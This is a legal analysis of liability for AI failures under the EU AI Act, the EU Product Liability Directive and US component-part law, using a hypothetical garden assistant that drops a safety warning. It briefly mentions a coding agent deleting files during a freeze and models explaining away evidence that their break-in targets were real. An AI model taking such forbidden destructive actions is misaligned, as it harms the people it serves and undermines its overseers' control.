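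The amended timetable, given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, postpones the rules that define high-risk systems but not the chapter on reporting incidents. The duty to report under Article 73 has therefore formally applied since August 2026, even though the category of systems it covers does not yet legally exist.

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues", rather than fines, as the European Commission's first choice with developers of the most advanced models. If dialogue fails, the Commission can demand information, access to a model or changes that reduce risk.

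The Digital Omnibus will leave gaps even after 2027. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply will fall under them only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool released in November 2027 and changed little afterwards could remain exempt for years.

The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk rules do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements under the EU's machinery law by August 2028. The Omnibus lists the articles that these requirements must reflect, including Article 73 on incidents but not Article 25. So a manufacturer that built a high-risk assistant into the wood chipper itself would probably have to report accidents, but might have no right under Article 25 to be told about the model's known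 failure modes.

### Model cards and system cards

Developers were publishing documents about their models' weaknesses before any law required it. Teichmann traces the practice to the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. A standard card covers the model's design and training data, intended uses, test results (including those for different groups of people), known risks and failure modes, and advice on safe use. Developers of large models now also publish system cards, and Teichmann cites OpenAI's card for GPT-4 as a template for informing deployers, regulators and the people affected.

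Annex XII of the Act leaves out test results and failure modes, the parts of a model card that the software firm could have used. It therefore doesn't support Teichmann's view that the Act's documentation duty is closely aligned with model cards and ensures that integrators receive what they need.

Even a complete model card may not be enough, because the developer of a general-purpose model has to choose which settings to test, and an accurate figure from one setting can mislead a customer who uses another.

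A model card that accurately reported how Rodríguez Salgado's four leading models behaved with a neutral prompt would have been useless to a firm whose prompt told the model to stay consistent with earlier steps. Llama's perfect record in written answers would have been just as poor a guide to what it did in the simulated bank once it had a transfer tool. Behaviour is even harder to predict in specialised fields. Fine-tuning for medicine can make a model more or less safe, and a hospital could not learn which to expect from the original model's card.

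An integrator would learn more from a comparison of a model's results under different conditions than from another score. A model card could give results for the same questions with and without a length limit, or in chat and with tools. If a software firm saw that the model dropped warnings under a length limit, it would know to test for this before releasing its assistant.

Developers sometimes disclose their models' weaknesses, as Anthropic did when it reported that its models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. A firm building a security tool on those models can then cut off internet access in the test environment rather than rely on a prompt that calls it a simulation. But the finding came only after the break-ins, and such openness seems unusual, since Richards and colleagues found few official statements that companies had volunteered.

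### Could the developer warn everyone?

Developers asked for fuller cards can reasonably answer that no document can list every context. A popular model has thousands of business customers, each with its own prompt, documents and users. Schnurr worries that broad or speculative requests could overwhelm suppliers and delay their answers to important ones.

But a developer doesn't have to imagine every context if its customers tell it what went wrong. Suppose a strict length limit makes a model omit an essential warning in 2% of its answers to questions about dangerous machines. Two hundred companies use the model with such a limit, and each receives 20 of these questions a month.

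Chance that a given company sees no failure in a month: 0.98^20 ≈ 67%

Expected failures across all the companies: 200 × 20 × 0.02 = 80

In any month, about two thirds of the companies would have no failures, and most of the others would have one, which they could easily dismiss as a fluke. If only one failure in twenty led to a report, the developer would still receive about four reports a month. The companies might have only the model and the length limit in common, which would help the developer find the cause.

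The developer would find it only if the reports included the system prompts and someone had noticed that a fluent answer lacked a warning. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate an advantage that no single deployer has, however careful it is.

Once the developer has found the pattern, it should announce it without waiting to be asked. Schnurr distinguishes information that a supplier "pushes" to its customers from information that they "pull" by asking, and recommends using both. Pushing suits cases where the customer may not know that the information exists. The software firm was unlikely to ask whether short answers lose their warnings, because only someone who already suspected this would think to ask. Schnurr's list of what suppliers might share includes incidents found in other systems that use the same input, which is the notice the software firm needed.

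The objection about contexts is also somewhat weaker if a card describes conditions instead. A garden shop, a pharmacy and a bank are different contexts, but a two-sentence limit on answers is the same condition in all of them. Schnurr proposes similar categories, including how far performance varies between settings and what can make it worse. A developer could test the most common conditions before release and add others as reports came in. It couldn't test every combination, and a model that handles short answers and tools separately may fail when it has to handle both. The integrator would still have to test the finished product, but would know much better where to start.

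Secrecy is a stronger reason against disclosing some weaknesses than others. Publishing a way around a model's safeguards would help attackers. Schnurr suggests sending the most sensitive information to an authority or a trusted third party, but notes that Article 25(4) provides no stand-alone legal basis for either. Knowing that a model fails to mention the plug would not help anyone do much harm. A developer might still conceal that weakness to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits, but it could not plausibly claim to be protecting the public.

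Schnurr also suggests that the industry set up a shared incident database, as aviation and cybersecurity have done, partly because some serious failures will occur outside the Act's high-risk list. Such a database could have warned the software firm about short answers even if a pharmacy using the same model had noticed the problem first.

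## Who must compensate the injured person under EU product liability law?

A report to the AI Office might lead the developer to fix its model, but it would not get the customer compensation for the injured hand. The customer can seek that under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985 and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Liability under the new directive is strict, so the customer has to prove that a defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless.

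The new definition of a product expressly includes software. In the final draft, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), Recital 13 (one of the numbered explanations before the articles) treats software as a product even if it runs in the cloud, and treats anyone who provides an AI system under the AI Act as a manufacturer. It doesn't matter that the retailer's customers use the assistant for free, as long as the retailer offers it in the course of business. So the assistant is probably a product, but it is much less certain that a bad answer from it counts as a defect.

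### Germany is ready and Austria is not

A directive requires EU countries to pass certain laws but does not itself let one private party sue another, so the customer needs a national law. Germany's law began as a government bill from February, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the Bundestag passed the act in October and that it applies from 9 December.

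Austria is late in implementing the Directive. Januschewsky (2026) wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the consultation on the Austrian draft had closed on 12 November, but the government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Until a new law is in force, Austrian courts must interpret the existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but that interpretation may not extend to software.

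Which rules apply also depends on the launch date. The 1985 rules still govern products placed on the market before 9 December 2026, and according to recital 3, the meaning of "product" under those rules was uncertain. This example therefore assumes that the garden retailer launches its assistant in Germany in January 2027 and that the accident happens that spring.

### Three possible defendants

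The software firm is the most obvious defendant because it developed the assistant. It can't avoid liability by blaming the model, because a manufacturer is also liable for damage caused by a defective component that it built into its product or connected to it.

The retailer is probably a manufacturer as well. Article 4(10) defines "manufacturer" to include anyone who has a product designed or made, and anyone who presents themselves as the manufacturer by putting their name or trademark on it. The retailer offers the assistant under its own brand, so it can be strictly liable even if it wrote none of the code. The AI Act has a similar rule about branding, but only for high-risk systems.

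The retailer's liability could depend on whose name the chat window carries. If it carried the software firm's name instead, and the retailer had simply bought a finished product, the retailer might be only a distributor. A distributor is liable only if the customer can't identify a responsible company in the EU, asks the distributor to name either such a company or its own supplier, and gets no answer within a month.

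The developer's liability depends partly on whether its model is a component. The Product Liability Directive defines a component as any tangible or intangible item, raw material or related service that is integrated into a product or connected to it. A model that the assistant reaches over the internet seems to fit this definition. If it does, the developer is liable under Article 8(1)(b) if the model was defective and made the assistant defective.

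If the developer is based outside the EU, as many are, the customer can also sue the model's importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. Wagner (2026) warns in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an expert opinion for the Bundestag, that such representatives often act for many foreign manufacturers and reportedly don't always have the money to pay. The wood chipper customer needs them less, because the retailer and the software firm are both easy to sue.

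The Directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If the software firm had built the assistant on such a model, the firm, not the model's developer, would be liable for the model's defects. This exception is harder to apply to a large company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services. Under Recital 14, posting software in an open repository doesn't count as supplying it to the market unless this happens in the course of a commercial activity, and the parties could dispute whether the company's release was part of one.

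### When the model itself is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, a court considers all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and the foreseeable effect of other products used with it.

The assistant does badly on nearly all of these points. It serves the general public, people will obviously ask a garden shop's assistant about jammed machines, and an answer about opening the housing should tell them to unplug the machine first. If its answers count as part of the product, a court would probably find the assistant defective.

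The case against the model is weaker, because the model includes the warning at its default settings. The customer can reply that developers expect businesses to ask for short answers, so a length limit is a foreseeable use of the model. The customer could also cite the developer's publicity. If the developer had published a rule about basic safety information like the one in Anthropic's constitution, people would be entitled to expect more of the model. Showing that a rival's model kept the warning would help the customer less, since a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

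Even if the model was defective, Article 11(1)(f) gives the developer a defence as a component supplier. The developer escapes liability if it proves that the defect in the finished product is attributable to the product's design, or to instructions that the product's manufacturer gave the component's manufacturer. The second ground doesn't cover system prompts, because the software firm gave those instructions to the model, not to the developer. It would cover a case where the firm had ordered a specially trained model and specified that it must always be brief.

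The developer would have to rely on the first part and argue that the two-sentence limit belongs to the assistant's design. It does, but the accident also depended on how the model handled the limit, and the Directive does not specify whether a defect is "attributable" to the design when the design was only half the cause. If half were enough, developers would almost always escape liability, because nearly every product has a system prompt that contributed something. It seems more sensible to ask whether a sound model should have coped with the design. A sound model should cope with a two-sentence limit but could not be expected to cope with a prompt that told it never to mention electricity, and in that second case the developer should win.

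Either way, the customer would still have claims against the software firm and the retailer. The defence mainly affects how much the developer contributes, unless both other companies run out of money.

### Can a system prompt create a new manufacturer?

If the software firm wrote the two-sentence limit before the launch, the limit was part of the original design. But the retailer might have added it in March, after complaints that the assistant talked too much. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product.

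If product safety law defines "substantial modification", as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, that definition applies. Otherwise, the Directive's two-part test applies. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing hazard or increase the risk.

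A system prompt that turned the garden assistant into a medical adviser would clearly meet this test, because it would change the assistant's purpose and create new hazards. It is less certain that the length limit does. The limit increased the risk and arguably changed the assistant's performance, because the assistant could no longer give full repair instructions. But if the software firm supplied a menu for setting answer length, it must have foreseen that customers would choose short answers. The retailer is more likely to have made a substantial modification if it typed the limit into an open text box that the firm had left out of its risk assessment.

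The modification must also be outside the manufacturer's control. Under the Directive, a manufacturer has control if it authorises or consents to a change, but also if it can supply software updates. The software firm can update the assistant whenever it likes. Read literally, this means nothing the retailer did to the assistant could be outside the firm's control, and Article 8(2) would hardly ever apply to cloud software. The law professor Christiane Wendehorst (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, counts this definition of control among the Directive's weak points.

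The German government's bill largely avoids the problem because its only test is whether someone made the modification without the manufacturer's consent, but this leaves the question of what counts as consent. Under Recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection with another product merely by making it technically possible. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer does not consent to everything a retailer might type in a text box merely by providing one.

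The point makes little difference for this retailer, since its branding probably makes it a manufacturer anyway. It matters more for a deployer that rewrites the prompt but keeps the vendor's name on the product. That deployer could become strictly liable unless it proved that the defect was in a part of the product its change did not affect.

### A hosted model stays under the developer's control

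Manufacturers of ordinary goods can usually defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left them. A developer that runs its model on its own servers mostly loses this defence. It can still update the model, so under Article 11(2) it remains liable if the defect is due to software, including an update, or to the lack of an update needed for safety.

If the model kept its warnings in January but a February update made it drop them from short answers, the developer couldn't use the January version as a defence. The software firm would also be liable to the customer, even though it may not have known about the change, because it presumably agreed to the developer's updates when it built on a hosted model.

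A developer can also become liable by doing nothing. Suppose reports from a pharmacy and a bank show that the model omits warnings from short answers. The developer can retrain the model or warn its customers, but only retraining would be an update. If safety requires that update and the developer never supplies it, the developer can't defend itself by arguing that nobody knew about the weakness at launch. A firm that downloads a model's weights and runs its own copy may be able to refuse updates. The developer then has much less control over that copy, which makes the case for holding the developer responsible for later problems much weaker.

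A company that did not know about a defect can also avoid liability by proving that, while it controlled the product, scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This standard is objective, so it isn't enough that the developer had never tried its model with a length limit. Fifteen questions about dangerous machines might have revealed the problem. Wagner knows of no manufacturer that has succeeded with this defence in Germany in 40 years.

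### Getting hold of the system prompt

The customer can't prove much with a screenshot, but under Article 9 the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The defendant's evidence here would include the system prompt, the logs and any earlier complaints about missing warnings. The court can also order the defendant to present it in an easily understandable way, which matters when there are a million lines of logs. Disclosure must be proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets.

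As Wagner explains, the right exists only once the customer has sued, and only against the defendant. A customer who sues just the retailer can't use it to get the developer's test results. The customer also can't use it to get incident reports from a public authority, even if the developer has told the AI Office about the same weakness. The customer therefore has a reason to sue all three companies at once, including one that may turn out to have done nothing wrong.

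Several presumptions in Article 10 also help the customer, although a defendant can rebut each of them:

- If a defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court presumes the same if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
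- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the customer need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The obvious malfunction rule suits a coding agent that deletes files during a freeze much better than an assistant that gives a fluent answer with one step missing. The rule on safety requirements won't help much either, because the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems probably don't apply to the garden assistant. But an injured hand is the kind of harm one would expect from a missing warning about the plug. The last presumption may be the most useful against the developer, since few outsiders can explain why a neural network left out a sentence.

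### One company pays first

Under Article 12, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the customer can claim the whole amount from any of them. A company can't reduce what it owes the customer by proving that someone else contributed to the accident. The court may reduce the award if the customer was partly at fault, and reaching into a machine that is still plugged in may well count as fault.

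Suppose the loss is €100,000 and the court deducts 20% for the customer's own fault. The customer collects the remaining €80,000 from the retailer, which can then seek recourse from the others. Under the Bundesregierung's bill, the shares depend on the circumstances, and especially on who mainly caused the damage. If the court finds the model defective and assigns half of the responsibility to the software firm and a quarter each to the retailer and the developer, the result is:

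| | Share | If everyone can pay | If the software firm is insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | 50% | €40,000 | €0 |
| Retailer | 25% | €20,000 | €40,000 |
| Developer | 25% | €20,000 | €40,000 |

The last column reflects the German civil code's rule that the remaining debtors share what an insolvent debtor can't pay. The customer receives €80,000 in both cases. Joint liability therefore moves the risk of insolvency from the injured person to the companies, which chose to do business with one another.

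The retailer can recover money under Article 14 only from companies that are liable under the Directive. If the developer proves that the defect came from the assistant's design, the retailer and the software firm must also bear the developer's €20,000, unless a contract gives them another claim. The Directive also lets a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its own product waive recourse against that firm by contract. Wagner points out that German companies could agree on this anyway, but that a court might not uphold a waiver in standard terms.

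### Losses that the Directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used for work at all. Recital 24 excludes pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination unless they follow from one of these harms.

Applied to failures like those described earlier, the rules would give these results in the EU:

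| Failure | Loss | Can the person claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant omits the warning about the plug | Injured hand | Yes, if the answer counts as part of the product |
| A chatbot gives harmful dieting advice | Medically recognised illness | Yes, on the same condition |
| A hiring tool ranks an applicant unfairly | A lost job | No |
| A city's chatbot misinforms an employer about tips | Fines or lost wages | No |
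| A coding agent deletes a company's database | Business data | No |
| An agent deletes someone's family photos | Private data | Yes, but there may be no loss to claim if a free backup exists |

Hiring is one of the main uses of AI that the AI Act regulates, but an applicant whom the hiring tool wrongly rejects can't get compensation under this Directive. The garden assistant is probably outside the Act's high-risk rules, but it can cause an injury that the Directive covers. A company therefore can't tell from its duties under one law how exposed it is to liability under the other.

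A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses their money. This gap is clearest with financial agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan makes the customer bear losses from an AI agent.

Some of these limits are hard to defend. Wagner gives the example of a defective product that causes a crash, damaging a private car and a delivery van. The car's owner can claim under product liability law, but the van's owner can't if the van is used only for business. Wagner calls this absurd.

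### Is bad advice a product at all?

The compensation claim could fail at the first step, because Recital 13 excludes information from the definition of a product and the assistant supplied only two sentences of information.

The exclusion follows the Court of Justice's 2021 *Krone* judgment. An Austrian newspaper had printed a health tip telling readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed it had a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because advice is a service, the old directive covered only products, and the bad advice was not a characteristic of the printed paper.

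Wagner concedes that the distinction between products and services is weaker now that the new Directive covers some digital services, but he reads recital 13 as preserving the result. He sees no claim under product liability law if a chatbot gives grossly wrong medical advice and someone falls ill. By that reasoning, the wood chipper customer has no claim under the Directive against any of the three companies.

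This argument has some merit, since it would be odd if a sentence in an e-book created no liability and the same sentence from a chatbot did. Wagner also argues that the concept of a defect is a poor tool for weighing freedom of information against people's right to protect their reputation and privacy. That is a good reason to keep defamation out of product liability, which the Directive's list of compensable damage already does, but a much weaker reason to exclude physical injuries such as an injured hand.

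The recital can also be read another way. Its examples of information are the content of digital files, such as e-books and media files, and "the mere source code of software", all of which are fixed before anyone uses them. According to the same recital, software can cause damage "through its execution", and the assistant's answer did not exist until the software ran. In *Krone*, one could separate the advice from the sheet of paper and find nothing wrong with the paper. But the assistant's whole function is to answer questions, so without its answers a court would have hardly anything whose safety it could judge.

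Recital 17 offers further support. It lists digital services that count as components of a product, including live traffic data for a navigation system and a service that uses a device's sensors to track a user's health. Both supply information for a person to act on. Unlike a stand-alone assistant, they belong to a larger product, but they show that the European Parliament and Council did not mean to exclude everything that reaches people as information. The exclusion of information also appears only in a recital. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, and the article that defines a product includes software without any exception for the information it provides.

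The second reading seems better, but a court could easily prefer Wagner's, and the Court of Justice has yet to rule on the new text. The customer would be safer with a claim that doesn't depend on which reading is correct. If the chipper's blades can start while the housing is open, the machine itself may be defective, and its manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming the assistant.

The result could also change if the chipper's manufacturer had supplied the assistant instead of a printed manual. Under Article 7, a product's instructions for use and maintenance can make it defective. The missing warning would then be a fault in the chipper's own instructions, and *Krone* would not bar the claim. The same would be true if the retailer sold the chipper under its own brand.

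### Deployers that are not manufacturers

Suppose the software firm's name is on the chat window, the retailer has changed nothing, and the retailer's managers have ignored a month of complaints about missing warnings. The retailer is not a manufacturer, so it owes nothing under the Directive once it has named its supplier, although it may be the most to blame. The customer would have to sue the retailer under national law and usually prove that it was at fault. A customer who bought the chipper from the retailer might also have a claim for breach of contract. The Directive does not affect either kind of claim.

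In 2022, alongside the new product liability rules, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue under national fault rules. It would have given them a right to evidence and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output, but it would not have created strict liability. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

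Wagner thinks the Commission was right to abandon it. He also complains that German law now gives claimants a right to evidence in product liability cases but apparently not when they sue the same manufacturer for negligence. The wood chipper customer has a similar problem. The complaints that the retailer ignored are the best evidence of its fault, but the customer can't use the new right to obtain them because the retailer is not a manufacturer.

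Courts may fill part of the gap. Wendehorst notes that German judges can ease or even reverse the burden of proof in negligence cases, which could bring liability close to strict liability. They could also treat a breach of a duty under the AI Act as a ground for compensation. Wendehorst expects this to make liability less predictable for companies, and thinks the idea that companies benefit when lawmakers leave the matter to judges is largely mistaken.

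*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are now divided over whether to bring back AI liability rules. Reviving the 2022 text would do little for the wood chipper customer, because that text gave a right to evidence only for high-risk systems. New rules would also have to cover ordinary assistants before the customer could use them to see the complaints in the retailer's inbox.

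## When does US law reach the maker of the model inside another company's product?

Suppose the wood chipper accident happens in Tennessee instead of Germany. The customer can still claim compensation for a defective product, but US product liability is mostly state law, though proposed federal statutes could change that. Judges developed much of this law case by case. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises it in Restatements, which aren't binding in a state until its courts adopt them. Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* covers companies that supply a component of someone else's product, so it is the most important rule for the developer of the garden assistant's model.

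Tennessee's Supreme Court adopted section 5 after an accident somewhat like this one. Drowota (2001), in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al*, describes a factory line of Komatsu presses. Each press had a light curtain, which stopped the line if anything broke an infrared beam. The factory's layout placed an unloading robot inside the beam of one press, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. Davis reached in to remove scrap metal, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, partly because the press had not been unreasonably dangerous when it left Komatsu's factory. The appeals court then asked the Tennessee court whether state law protected component makers in this way, and it said yes. Drowota found that every court to consider the question had agreed. California's highest court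 has since applied the same rule, which Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* quotes in a model jury instruction.

### Two ways to reach a supplier

Under section 5, a supplier is liable for harm caused by the finished product in two situations:

- The component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm.
- The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

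In any other case the supplier is not liable, however dangerous the finished product is. The official comments to section 5 explain that a supplier would otherwise have to scrutinise products it had no role in developing. They also describe what substantial participation involves, and the table applies those descriptions to a model.

| What the supplier does | A comparable act by a model's developer | Substantial participation? |
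|---|---|---|
| Designs a component to work specifically in the buyer's product | Designs a special version of the model for the garden assistant | Yes |
| Helps change the product so that it accepts the component | Sends engineers to rework the assistant's prompt and document search | Yes |
| Plays a substantial role in choosing the component | Studies the shop's needs and picks the model | Yes |
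| Simply builds a component to the buyer's specifications | Trains a version exactly as the software firm ordered | No |
| Provides technical services or advice | Publishes a guide to writing prompts and answers support questions | Not by itself |

A developer that sells the same access to everyone would usually be in the last row. One that sends its engineers to an important customer could easily be in the second row. That would leave the developer less protected than if it had not sent them, even though they may well make the product safer.

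### What a defect in a model would look like

The American Law Institute distinguishes manufacturing defects, design defects, and defects in instructions or warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in a single blade. This category hardly fits a model, since every customer uses the same weights.

A design defect affects every copy of a product. Under the Restatement, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Courts in some states instead consider whether the product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The customer could run the assistant's exact prompt on several other models from the same time. If most of them fitted the warning into two sentences, that would be good evidence that a safer design was available at a reasonable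 cost. This comparison would help less under the EU directive.

The third kind of defect depends on who needed a warning. According to The Florida Bar, a supplier generally has no duty to warn people about the finished product if its component is not defective and it has not substantially participated in the product's design. Even if a duty to warn exists, the supplier can satisfy it by making sure that an expert buyer understands the danger, because the buyer knows what it is making and can reach the people who will use it. This is often called the sophisticated purchaser or knowledgeable intermediary defence.

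### The Teflon in the jaw

The closest older parallel to a deployment-specific failure involves Teflon, which the chemical company DuPont sold for uses from frying pans to pipe insulation. A company called Vitek put a thin Teflon film into implants for the jaw joint. The film broke up under load, and patients suffered pain and damage to the surrounding bone. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont in about 280 cases. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit ruled against them, and Bowman (1996) explains why in *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation*.

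DuPont had given a fairly specific warning. In 1967, when it learned that Vitek's future founder, Charles Homsy, wanted Teflon for medical use, it wrote to the hospital where he worked. DuPont said that it had not done the necessary long-term studies and that, according to published reports, pure Teflon implants tended to disintegrate in load-bearing joints. It made the hospital sign a disclaimer before it would sell. Homsy replied that he knew the studies, called DuPont's account of them "crucially incomplete" and said that later research had solved the problem. He signed a similar disclaimer in 1977. The US Food and Drug Administration allowed the implants onto the market in 1983 and ordered their removal in 1991.

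The trial court thought these warnings were enough to protect DuPont, since Vitek was an expert buyer that understood the risk. The appeals court instead asked why the component had turned out to be unsuitable. DuPont could be liable if the film itself was flawed, but if the film was sound and just wrong for the use Vitek had chosen, the defect was in the implant's design and only Vitek was responsible. The patients objected that DuPont could foresee the use. The majority considered this irrelevant, because a duty based on foreseeability would force suppliers to keep an expert in every customer's line of business. It also thought it unfair to make DuPont insure an implant that cost at least $50 and contained a few cents' worth of Teflon.

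Bowman notes exceptions for parts specially designed for a particular use and for suppliers with some control over the finished product's design. Neither applied to DuPont.

One judge dissented, arguing that a jury could find from the patients' evidence that DuPont knew what Vitek was making and knew that Teflon would fail in such an implant however Vitek designed it. Holding DuPont to what it already knew would not require suppliers to research their customers' products. This seems a good answer to the majority's point about experts, but it is a weaker argument against DuPont itself, which had passed on much of what it knew, although the dissenting judge wanted a jury to consider whether DuPont should also have stopped selling.

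### Where a hosted model is unlike Teflon

The developer of the garden assistant's model could make most of the arguments DuPont made. Its model has thousands of safe uses, the software firm chose the two-sentence limit, and the developer can't employ an expert on wood chippers, pharmacies and every other business its customers are in. It also earns very little from a two-sentence answer.

But the majority relied on the fact that a material designed differently would no longer have been Teflon. The same properties that ruined the implant made the material useful elsewhere. A model that has learned to keep an essential warning in a short answer is still the same kind of product, and probably a better one for other customers too. So a reasonable alternative design could exist for a model, though none could for Teflon.

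The majority also refused to hold a supplier responsible for any accident "after that component part leaves the supplier's hands". A hosted model never leaves the developer's hands, and the developer can still update it. DuPont could only stop selling Teflon, as it did in 1989, which didn't help patients who already had the implant. The comparison with a raw material is therefore much less convincing for a hosted model, though Teflon is a better match for a model whose weights the software firm has downloaded and runs itself.

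Using the film in a jaw was also unusual, whereas answering the public briefly is one of the most ordinary uses of a language model. These differences alone do not make a developer liable, because section 5 still requires a defect or substantial participation. They mainly make it harder for the developer to argue that a sound component was put to the wrong use.

### What *Garcia* decided about Google

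A federal judge in Florida applied section 5 to a language model in May 2025. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide the year before, after months of heavy use of Character.AI, an app in which chatbots play characters. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google. All the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case.

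In its *Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of the claims proceed. On a motion to dismiss, a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they would state a valid claim. The court therefore made no finding about what Google did or what caused the death.

Garcia alleged that the founders of Character Technologies had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google, and that Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. The founders left and started the company. According to the complaint, the model behind its app "was invented and initially built at Google", and Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. Google later supplied the cloud computing and specialised chips that ran it, and in 2024 paid $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to the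 company's model and the founders' return to Google.

The judge distinguished supplying a component from publishing research that others build on. If Garcia had meant only that the app used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public, Google would not have supplied a component. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own technology to the app and that the model's human-like manner made the app defective, which was enough for the component claim to survive.

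The judge's reasoning on substantial participation is harder to accept. It rests largely on Google's cloud services and chips, without which, Garcia alleged, the app "wouldn't be a product". The same is true of any product that runs on a hosted model. Under the official comments to section 5, technical services alone do not count as substantial participation. The judge also contrasted Google with a supplier that had helped a carmaker design its seats and still had not participated enough. It would be odd to treat renting out computers as more substantial participation than helping to design the seats.

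The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, worries that the ruling could make any developer strictly liable for whatever other firms build on its model. Developers might then stop licensing models and sell only their own products. The worry is fair for the cloud services, but otherwise it probably reads too much into the order. A plaintiff would still have to show that the model was defective or that integrating it made the product defective, and few developers have ties to a customer like those Garcia alleged.

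A separate claim that Google aided and abetted wrongdoing by Character Technologies also survived. Such a claim requires actual knowledge, and the judge thought Google's internal reports about LaMDA's dangers could support an inference that Google had that knowledge. Developers may see this as another reason not to study their models' weaknesses, but a better response is to pass their findings on to customers, as DuPont did.

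Google told Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, 2025). McWaters and Stubblefield note in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (2026) that the judge refused to let the defendants appeal the ruling early. In January 2026 a court filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with all of the defendants, including Google, so no court will now decide who was right. Duffy reported for CNN that the terms were not immediately available. The court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Other judges may find the component ruling persuasive, but it does not bind them.

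### Product, service or speech?

The defendants in *Garcia* made two broader arguments that any developer could use. They argued that the app was a service, which would put it outside product liability, and that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected the chatbot's output.

American courts generally don't treat ideas and words as products. They have refused to do so for the text of the game *Dungeons & Dragons* and for the story and images of a video game. The judge in *Garcia* likewise did not treat the app as a product so far as the claims arose from the ideas or expressions within it. But the judge did treat it as a product so far as the claims arose from design choices, such as the lack of an age check, the characters' human mannerisms, and the absence of any way to exclude indecent material.

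The judge agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The judge questioned whether words generated by a language model express anything if no person chose the message. The case settled, so the constitutional question remains open.

Goldman thinks both conclusions are wrong. He argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only real uncertainty is who the speaker is. He also thinks the line between design and content is illusory, because nobody can describe a defect in an app without describing what the app does. This second objection is strong in the wood chipper case. "The assistant drops safety warnings when its answers are short" describes a design problem, and "the answer didn't mention the plug" describes content, but they are the same failure. A court would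 hear the claim if it took the design view, but might dismiss it if it took the content view. The design view seems better here because the customer doesn't object to any opinion or idea in the answer, and the fault would recur with other machines and other wording.

A customer who loses on this point may still be able to sue for negligence, which doesn't require a product but does require proof of carelessness. McWaters and Stubblefield, defence lawyers, cite a 2023 California ruling that social media platforms were not products but that the negligence claims against them could continue. In March 2026 a jury found Instagram and YouTube liable for negligent design and operation. But negligence is less help against a supplier. In the Teflon case, the patients' negligence claim failed for the same reason as their strict liability claim.

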